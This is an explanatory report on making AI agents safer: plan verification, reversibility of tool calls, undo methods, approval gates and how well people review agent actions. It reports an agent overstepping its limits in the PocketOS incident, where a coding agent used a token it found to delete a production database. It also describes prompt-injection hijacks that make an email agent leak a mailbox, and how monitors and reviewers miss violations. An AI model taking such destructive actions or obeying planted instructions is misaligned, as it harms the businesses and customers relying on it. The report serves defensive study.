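Security researchers call the interval between checking a fact and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which could have changed in the meantime.

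Conditions can change even in the short time between an agent's decision and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen where to click but before the click lands, so that the same click does something else. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this weakness was common across ten open-source browser agents. Plan verification makes the gap longer because the verifier finishes before the first call, so any fact it relied on for the last call must stay true for the whole run.

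One remedy is to merge the check and the action into a single tool, so that the model doesn't have to interpret the first result before the second call. In Lilienthal and Hong's tests, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, which still leaves an attacker a little time to change the data. A tool can close the gap completely if it doesn't act on changed data, for example by deleting a file only if it is still the version the agent read.

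### Model calls inside the plan

Michelle's plan contains a model call, `summarize_emails`, whose output no verifier can predict, so a sound verifier assumes that the call may return any value of the declared type and approves the plan only if it is safe for all of them. This works well for rules about where data may go. In this case, the plan returns the summary only to Michelle, whatever it contains.

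Plan verification works less well when a model's output decides what happens next. Suppose a plan deletes every message that a model labels as spam. The verifier can prove that the plan deletes only messages with that label, but a planted instruction might cause the model to label a signed contract as spam, and deleting the contract would satisfy the specification. A narrower specification that only allows the plan to move messages to a spam folder would make even the worst labeling error much less damaging.

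The proof also doesn't cover an agent that can still choose its own calls, so the harness has to either execute the plan itself or refuse any call that isn't in the plan.

### When the next step depends on the last result

Many tasks have no complete plan to verify before the agent starts. Suppose Michelle asks an agent to find out why a supplier's system rejected an invoice and to fix the problem. The rejection notice may mention a missing tax number, a wrong amount or a closed account. Each requires different steps, and the supplier's next reply may raise another problem. Dantas and colleagues consider this the normal case for deployed agents, and none of their 38 studies provides an advance guarantee that a plan built step by step like this is safe.

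The agent could try to write a branch for every possible reply, so that one proof covers the whole run before it acts. But the number of paths multiplies at every stage, and many real replies will fit none of the branches. A final branch that stops and asks Michelle keeps the plan finite and safe, but leaves some tasks unfinished.

Alternatively, the agent could write a new plan after each surprise and submit it to the verifier. The verifier must then account for the steps already taken. Otherwise one plan could fetch the mail, a second could email an outsider, and both would pass. Replanning also weakens the protection against prompt injection, because the model writes the new plan after reading untrusted text. The verifier will still reject steps that the specification forbids, but not harmful steps that nobody thought to forbid. Earlier steps may also have left no permitted way to finish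 the task. For example, the agent may withdraw the old invoice and then discover that it lacks permission to submit a new one.

Nearly all the enforcement systems in the review respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it or ending the task. The exception, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one but does not produce a new sequence of steps.

The third response is to verify only the next segment of the plan. Each segment $i$ has an assumption $A_i$ about the state in which it starts and a guarantee $G_i$ about the state in which it ends. The segments fit together if

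$$G_i \Rightarrow A_{i+1}$$

for every $i$. This is enough to enforce a prohibition, provided the verifier remembers the relevant history, because every breach happens at a particular step in some segment. It isn't enough for an obligation such as "the supplier eventually receives a valid invoice", since each segment may leave that to the next. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between segments that an agent generates as it goes among the open problems.

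A checker that examines only a few steps at a time is weaker still. VerifyLLM, which checks robots' task plans, uses a sliding window of steps and worked best with windows of five. If such a checker keeps no record of earlier steps, it cannot check a rule that links step 1 to step 8.

### How long a verified plan can be

Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering tasks can take more than 100 actions, and autonomous research tasks more than 500. Their review attributes the 5-to-30 range to different studies in different places, so the range is better read as a rough summary of what researchers had tried by May 2026 than as a measured limit.

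Long plans can be hard to verify because the number of situations a plan might reach can grow exponentially with the number of steps whose results are unknown. Length alone doesn't cause this difficulty. A program can check a fixed list of 500 calls in one pass, and the workflow tool of Xavier and colleagues handled an artificial graph of 5,000 steps. For long plans, Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying only the dangerous parts, such as logins, deletions and payments, or starting with a coarse model of the plan and adding detail only where a possible violation appears.

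### Verifying the framework instead of the plan

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) avoid the planning problem by proving a property of the software between the model and the world. They assume the model may make any request, as a sound verifier does for a model call inside a plan. The framework accepts only a fixed set of action types, and the proof covers every sequence of these actions that any model could request.

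Let $s$ be the framework's state before a step, $a$ the requested action, $e$ the effect the framework produces and $s'$ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition $\Pi$ on these four, and the theorem is that

$$\Pi(s, a, e, s') \text{ holds at every step, for every sequence of actions.}$$

Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy whatever actions arrive. They then prove that the simplified model can match every step of the detailed one. When the framework rejects a request, that step counts as having no outside effect.

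The program verifier Dafny confirmed three properties of an agent running on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface of four action types. The agent can read files only inside its workspace, can call only tools on an approved list, and can't exceed a fixed number of steps. Checking each path through the framework took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. The result does not depend on the model's training or intentions, so it remains valid if a more capable model replaces the current one.

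The theorem leaves the content of $\Pi$ to whoever writes the policy. If `send_email` is on the approved list and there is no rule about recipients, the framework will let the agent send Michelle's mailbox to an attacker, and all three properties will still hold. A policy can include her company's prohibition, because the state can record that the agent has read mail. But $\Pi$ applies to one step at a time, so it can't be used to require that the agent eventually finish or to detect a leak by comparing two runs. Moon and Varshney also exclude properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a message is truthful.

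The guarantee also holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified interface. An approved tool that runs arbitrary shell commands would make the guarantee nearly worthless. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces, with a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from anything that bypasses them.

In one experiment, a wrong specification passed every test. Language models wrote the formal specifications from a template, and three automated tests checked for any that were malformed or too weak. One of the two example agents did not fit the template, and when the model was given that agent's code, it left a field of the template empty. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries, it was automatically true. The Dafny verifier accepted the proof, although that part of the agent's behaviour had not been checked.

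### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

Defenders of plan verification can reply that these failures are easier to handle because the assumptions are explicit. A company that trusts an agent because it behaved well in testing also relies on its tools and rules, but may never have written down what it expects of them. Moon and Varshney argue that a mismatch between a specification and the running software leaves an audit trail, can be repaired, and doesn't become harder to find as models become more capable.

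The reply is strongest for tools and for departures from the plan. A company can compare a tool's code with its description before approving it, as Shi and colleagues did, and the harness can compare every call with the plan. For specifications, Acar and Goldweber's method produces a formula describing the cases that the candidate specifications leave undecided. Someone can turn that formula into a question for the user, such as whether a certificate without a payment token is enough.

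Monitoring is less reliable when nobody knows in advance which facts matter. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o label pairs of tools that might leave a dangerous gap between checking something and using it, then watched for those pairs as the agent worked. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks from the benchmark's reference steps and 14% from the agent's own steps. The monitor relied only on the tool descriptions, whereas the researchers had also considered what the user wanted.

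Dantas and colleagues describe the problem of testing a specification as circular, because proving that a formula captures what people meant would require another formula already known to capture it. People can try the formula on examples and correct it, but only for situations they think of. Monitoring a tool contract can also catch a breach too late, for example when the only sign of it is a record of data that has already left the company.

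## When does a check after the fact come too late?

A late check does little harm if someone can still undo what the agent did. If Michelle's agent files a message in the wrong folder, an auditor can find the mistake in the trace a week later and move the message back. But if the agent sends a summary of her inbox to an attacker, an auditor who finds out even a minute later can't get it back.

### Undoing an action in theory

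Researchers in automated planning have an exact definition of an action that can be undone. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe the world as a list of facts that are either true or false. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true. An action $a$ may require certain facts, and it deletes some facts and adds others:

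$$a[s] = (s \setminus \mathit{del}(a)) \cup \mathit{add}(a)$$

The action is reversible in $s$ if some sequence of further actions $\pi$ leads back to where it started:

$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

An action is *uniformly* reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of actions undoes it from every state in the set. Suppose a mail tool has a function `mark_read`, which marks a message as read whatever its status was before. Undoing the call means marking the message unread if it was unread before, and doing nothing if it was already read. No single sequence fits both cases, and they look the same after the call, so whoever wants to undo it must know what the status was. Overwriting a file poses the same problem, with many more possible earlier states.

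It can be hard even to find out whether an action has a uniform reverse sequence, which is a single sequence of actions that undoes it in every state. Faber and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete when the sequence must have a reasonable length.

### What undo requires in practice

An operator can't carry out a reverse sequence without the necessary information and permission. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for exact restoration. The full earlier state must be on record, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The operator must already be able to write that state back without help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that contains a supplier's old account number meets the first condition, but it doesn't give anyone permission to change the number back.

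When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may be good enough. This is a later action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund. An action is irreversible for an operator who cannot restore its effects with the means and authority available. Waghmare and Sufi divide tool calls into five classes (the examples here are illustrations):

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
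|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Fetching mail |
| R1, restorable | The operator writes back the recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Booking a hotel with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Revoking a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Sending private data to an outsider |

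Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A second message repairs the mistake if the agent gave a caterer the wrong time for lunch, but it doesn't help if the agent revealed a merger. The right class therefore depends on what the policy protects as well as on the tool.

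### Why nobody can take back a disclosure

In planning terms, step 2 of Michelle's trace adds the fact "the attacker has the summary", and no action available to her company deletes that fact. She can remove the message from her sent folder, and her company can use last night's backup to restore the whole mailbox to how it was before the agent ran, but the attacker will still know about the investment rounds.

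Sometimes the company can make the leaked information worthless. If the summary contained a password, changing the password solves most of the problem. The company can't do anything similar if the summary disclosed a regulatory question. An "undo send" button doesn't help once the email has gone out, because it usually works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it.

Zhai and colleagues prove a proposition about a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. If an action the agent has already taken conflicts with the new instructions, then depending on the type of action, the agent can reverse it exactly, compensate for it with a penalty that no algorithm can avoid, or never fully satisfy the user because the action is irreversible. The proof follows directly from the definitions of these types, but it means that a more capable model can't reduce these penalties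 once the call has run. Developers can reduce them by giving tools a way to undo their effects, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted a database that seemed lost for about two days. The founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

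The volume held the production database. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, it had the same name in staging and in production. A single call deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

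When Crane published this account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored 30 minutes after they got in touch. That must refer to a later contact, since Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

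Railway's account differs from Crane's on several points. Crane wrote that the call had destroyed the backups, and cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab replies that the call only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the restored data came from.

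They also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab listed kinds with narrower access, but conceded that the broadest kind was the easiest to create by accident. Cooper blamed an outdated part of Railway's interface and a "rogue customer AI" with too much access, while Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor.

Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent's language model generated it after the deletion, when asked a question, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

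An auditor reading the trace would have spotted the forbidden call at once, but only after the data had been deleted. A full copy existed, but PocketOS had neither access to it nor the authority to restore it. PocketOS therefore could not reverse the deletion until Railway stepped in, although the repair took Railway little time. Even a complete restoration could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

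Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, which would have helped, but the agent's call bypassed the dashboard and took effect immediately. In February, Abdelwahab had described the code for delayed deletion, which still deleted a volume at once if the delay was switched off or if certain details, such as the user, were missing. A cautious design would delay the deletion when in doubt. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, so a check made within two days of a deletion can still be useful.

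### Acting first and checking the result

When an action can be undone, checking it afterwards can be the better choice. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *GoEX* at a time when people still usually read a model's proposed code before running it. Code is hard to understand, and they argued that people can often judge an action more easily once they see its result, just as it is easier to judge a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe. They accepted that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

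GoEx runs the agent's action, shows the user the result and offers to undo it. One of its two ways to undo an action is to perform an opposite action, which a language model writes in advance. For databases and files, GoEx first tests both actions on a small copy in an isolated environment. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the undo depends on the model having written the correct opposite action. For web services, GoEx records which undo actions worked, on the principle that the model may be "wrong at most once", though even one failure may be unacceptable for a large payment.

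The other way is to keep the earlier version. A database can hold a change as provisional until the user confirms it, and version-control software can store old copies of files. This guarantees that the user can restore the files or tables it covers, but it takes more storage and computing, and other users may have to wait for a provisional change to become final.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting the damage. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it. GoEx also unlocks only the credentials that a request needs, so a request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, doesn't unlock the user's bank account. A similar limit on Crane's token, which was for managing web domains, would have prevented its use to delete a database.

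Patil and colleagues describe a design but do not measure how often its undo succeeds. One of their examples of a reversible action is sending a Slack message, which the sender can delete. However, a coworker may already have read the message, and deleting it does not undo that.

A provisional change also works only inside one system. An agent that books a trip deals with an airline, a hotel and a car-rental firm, and none of them will hold a transaction open for the others. Database researchers proposed a solution in 1987 called a saga. Each step $T_i$ comes with a compensating step $C_i$. If the agent has completed $T_1, \dots, T_k$ and the next step fails, it runs the compensations in reverse order:

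$$C_k,\; C_{k-1},\; \dots,\; C_1$$

If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, and pays the cancellation fees. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply this idea of undoing completed steps to language models. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps, which undo earlier ones, while it builds the workflow. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can undo.

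Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a way to undo each step and scores it from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores high, a compensation loses points for any effects it leaves in place, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If an agent books a room, pays a deposit and emails the guest list to an outsider, the sequence scores 0 because the email can't be undone. Kang and colleagues warn that any way POLAR finds to undo a step is a hypothesis and may fail when someone tries it.

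An agent can sometimes undo a mistake without starting again. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, a user changed the instructions partway through tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Their method went back to just before the first action that conflicted with the new instructions and that the agent could not exactly reverse, and kept the earlier work. Over 1,008 runs, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, and the researchers had already sorted them into classes, so the agent never had to work out what it could undo.

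### Undo that erases someone else's work

Restoring the earlier state is right only if nobody else has changed anything since. Suppose an agent makes edit $a$ to a file $s$, and a colleague later makes edit $b$. The file is now $b[a[s]]$. Restoring a snapshot from before the agent's edit gives $s$, but the company wants $b[s]$, which keeps the colleague's edit and removes the agent's.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. One restores the saved copy regardless. Another restores it only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. The results were the same for all four test files:

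| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

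When a method restores nothing, a person has to sort out the two edits.

Similar problems occurred with Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits. The documented way to undo an agent's commit is to move the project back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had since added another, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. When the agent had committed while merging two versions of the project, the undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

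A test with the database program SQLite shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. The agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and the undo procedure deletes the table along with the colleague's row. The database now matches its state before the agent acted, so a check that only compares the two states would report a perfect recovery.

Some undo procedures avoid this. In another SQLite test, the agent changed a value, and the undo command restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. The command reversed the agent's change when nobody else had touched the row, and it kept a colleague's value when the colleague had since changed it.

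Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These experiments show that common undo procedures can fail, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, and no two edits happened at the same time.

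### When a pause is worth its cost

A company can decide whether to pause an action for review by comparing expected costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the action violates the policy, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches the violation, $L$ the loss that nobody can recover afterwards, and $c$ the cost of the review. Without a pause, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-d)L + c$. The pause pays when

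$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.1% of an agent's actions are violations, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and each review costs $2 of the reviewer's time.

| Action | Unrecoverable loss | Value of a review | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a confidential file to a client | $50,000 | 0.1% × 80% × $50,000 = $40 | Yes |
| Editing a document with version history | $5 | 0.1% × 80% × $5 = $0.004 | No |

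At these rates, a $2 review pays for itself once the unrecoverable loss exceeds $2,500.

Many actions fall in between, because the company can undo them only if it notices in time. Let $D$ be the full damage, $u$ the chance that someone notices and undoes the action in time, and $k$ the cost of doing so. Then

$$L = (1-u)\,D + u\,k$$

Suppose a deletion would cost $50,000 if it became final, but it is delayed by 48 hours. There is a 90% chance ($u$) that someone notices within that time, and reversing the deletion would then cost $200. The unrecoverable loss is $5,000 + $180 = $5,180, and a review is worth about $4 instead of $40. The delay removes most of the reason to pause, but only because someone is likely to look within 48 hours. If nobody reads the traces until the end of the month, $u$ falls towards zero and a review is again worth about $40.

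The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. An average violation rate of 0.1% is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that has just read an attacker's email. The reviewer's chance of catching a mistake depends on what the request shows. The PocketOS call identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and a reviewer who saw only that could easily have mistaken the volume for the staging copy. An expected-value calculation also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50, which is reasonable for a large company but not for one that a $50,000 loss would bankrupt.

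Stopping an agent also keeps it from doing legitimate work. When Kang and colleagues had POLAR refuse every call whose effects couldn't be undone well enough, average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task area, and the stronger models often did worse. A refusal disrupts legitimate work more than a review that ends in approval, but a cautious reviewer will also reject some harmless actions.

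### How often agents take irreversible actions

In a 2026 Anthropic study of how much autonomy people give their agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, according to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

The 0.8% is an average over tool calls, 49.7% of which were for software engineering, and Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* points out that code is easy to test, review and reverse. Its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so an agent that mostly emails customers would presumably have a much higher rate of irreversible actions. The rate also depends on how actions are classified, because Zhai and colleagues would count many of those emails as compensable.

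Waghmare and Sufi got a very different figure by counting tools. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers and classed 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. Their figure is a share of the tools available, while Anthropic's is a share of the actions agents took, and an agent may read dozens of files for every message it sends. The labels are also drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, the new rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six.

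If roughly 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a company that pauses only those will review about eight in every 1,000. If each review cost $2, that would come to $16, compared with $2,000 for reviewing every call. The saving depends on recognising those eight calls in advance. Someone who knew Railway's deletions only from its dashboard, which allowed 48 hours to undo them, would have wrongly classed the PocketOS call as reversible.

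## How do agents pause for review before an action with side effects?

A gate holds a risky call until someone approves or refuses it. This helps only if the gate detects risky calls before they run and the reviewer notices when something is wrong.

### One email at the gate

Suppose Michelle's hijacked agent has fetched her mail and now requests `send_email`, with a summary of her inbox as the text and an outside address as the recipient. A gate could handle the request like this:

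1. The harness intercepts the call and passes the tool's name and exact arguments to the gate.
2. The gate classifies the effect. An email to an outsider is irreversible.
3. The gate let `fetch_mail` run at once because it changed nothing, but it sends this call to Michelle for review.
4. The harness saves the agent's state, including the conversation and the pending call.
5. The gate shows Michelle the call and the evidence she needs to judge it.
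6. If Michelle approves, the gate checks that nothing relevant has changed since it asked her.
7. The harness executes exactly the call she approved. If she refuses, it returns the refusal to the agent as the result of the call.
8. The gate logs the request, the evidence, the decision and the outcome.

Saving the state lets Michelle answer hours later. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that stores its conversations in a database and regularly saves its internal state so that users can resume a session. But if the harness crashes just after sending an email and restarts from an earlier state, the agent may send the email again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to restrict such retries.

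The evidence matters because the pending call may look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose showing the user's original instruction, the exact call, and a statement of its overall consequence that links to the recorded events behind it. For Michelle, the screen might look like this:

```
You asked:     "Fetch and summarise my emails."
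Pending call:  send_email to an outside address
Content:       summary of the messages fetched in step 1
Consequence:   information from your mailbox would go to
               someone outside the company
```

The gate builds this screen from its own records, because a hijacked agent might describe the email as a routine backup. Michelle's approval applies only to the arguments she saw. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the gate has to request approval again.

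### How a gate classifies effects

Developers can label actions in advance. Magentic-UI uses three labels:

| Developer's label | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets it run |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model decide whether to ask the user |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |

The middle label is necessary because a click may open a menu or place an order, and the developer can't know which in advance.

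Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 adversarial scenarios, including requests to read private keys, fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against the default configuration. But the agent also ran in isolated containers and used a separate browser without the user's saved logins, so the result doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

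In a study of 12 people using the system, participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing. In a separate test on 162 research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a simulated user with extra information could correct its plan and answer its questions. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the test did not measure safety.

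A company that connects its agent to hundreds of outside tools may not be able to label every action itself. The Model Context Protocol lets each tool's server supply hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether it deals with the outside world. The protocol's specification warns that these hints are untrustworthy unless the server is trusted. Waghmare and Sufi translate them into their recovery classes:

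| Hints | Class |
|---|---|
| Read-only | R0, no effect |
| Not read-only, deals with the outside world | R4, irreversible |
| Not read-only, internal, destructive | R3, hard to recover |
| Not read-only, internal, not destructive | R1, restorable |

No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensable actions. Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes derived from the hints with those in their own registry for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33.

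Many of these differences would not change what a gate does. If a gate requires approval at R2 and above, 61 tools would be treated differently depending on whether it used the hints or the registry. Judged by the registry, the hints would cause unnecessary approval requests for 41 tools and let 20 run without the approval they need. The registry classes 14 of those 20 as irreversible. Both sources are imperfect, and the registry's labels are still drafts, so these disagreements don't prove that the hints are wrong.

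In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a gate that uses a language model to classify tools from their descriptions, then applies the user's rules, such as "never delete anything". In simulations, the gate failed to stop 14% of the tools that such a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the gate referred uncertain cases to the user, the share of prohibited tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but the share of permitted tools interrupted unnecessarily rose to 7%. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave inconsistent action labels to five of them.

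A tool's classification also reveals little about what a particular call will do. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database command that begins with `SELECT`, which normally only reads data, may run a function that changes something.

### Calls that are risky because of earlier steps

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable.

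Their monitor detects the problem by tracking where each file's contents came from. Each new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, as with the labels in Meijer's plan verifier. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", so missing evidence doesn't count as approval. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 when it kept no record of those steps.

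Waghmare and Sufi use a simpler rule. Once an agent has read any data, their session guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. Michelle's mailbox automaton applied the same idea to email.

Researchers tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counting the points where it would have paused. The runs came from AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack.

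| Rule for pausing | Attack actions paused | Approval requests per harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Pause high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 0.90 |
| Pause calls that write | 18 of 29 | 1.57 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1.57 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1.56 |

The session guard covered 11 more attacks than the read/write rule and made only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). But the last row shows that the whole gain depends on treating a web visit as a possible leak. A visit can leak data because an agent can put secret text into the address of the page it requests, where the site's owner can read it. On this evidence, a company whose agent has no web access would gain nothing by choosing the session guard over the read/write rule.

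The pauses were also simulated. Nobody approved or refused any calls, and the replay continued as if each call had gone ahead. Waghmare and Sufi had to decide which of their classes each benchmark tool belonged to, so the figures also depend on those judgements.

Either rule would interrupt most of the useful work. Under the session guard, only 119 of 770 harmless, successful runs would have finished without an approval request. Saving copies of files before editing them, so that the edits can be undone, removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

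### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic ran the study while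 deciding whether to replace most of these prompts with an automatic reviewer, which it sells.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

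Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Original instructions and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
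| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows could range from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Better organisation also made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display. In real use, bad requests are much rarer than one in two, so reviewers may become less attentive.

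A better display can create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. They missed small but important errors in the usual step-by-step display. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Watching the agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they often missed actions.

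People blocked fewer overreaching actions when they set rules in advance than when they decided on every action. Yan compared three arrangements with 113 people who had no professional software background. All of them supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People blocked 60% of these seven when they decided on every action, 54% when a model passed only doubtful actions to them, and 40% when they used standing rules they had written themselves. After statistical correction, the result for standing rules differed significantly only from the result for deciding on every action.

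The rules had little effect because 81% of them were "ask me". When asked, people with standing rules approved 67% of the actions that went beyond their request, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since the actions included buying an airport lounge pass and calling the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison is imperfect because people with standing rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan added some of these people after random assignment had ended.

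Sending more calls to a reviewer can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Reviewers also agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52) when they labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not.

Companies can test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, hand over to another reviewer or get more training.

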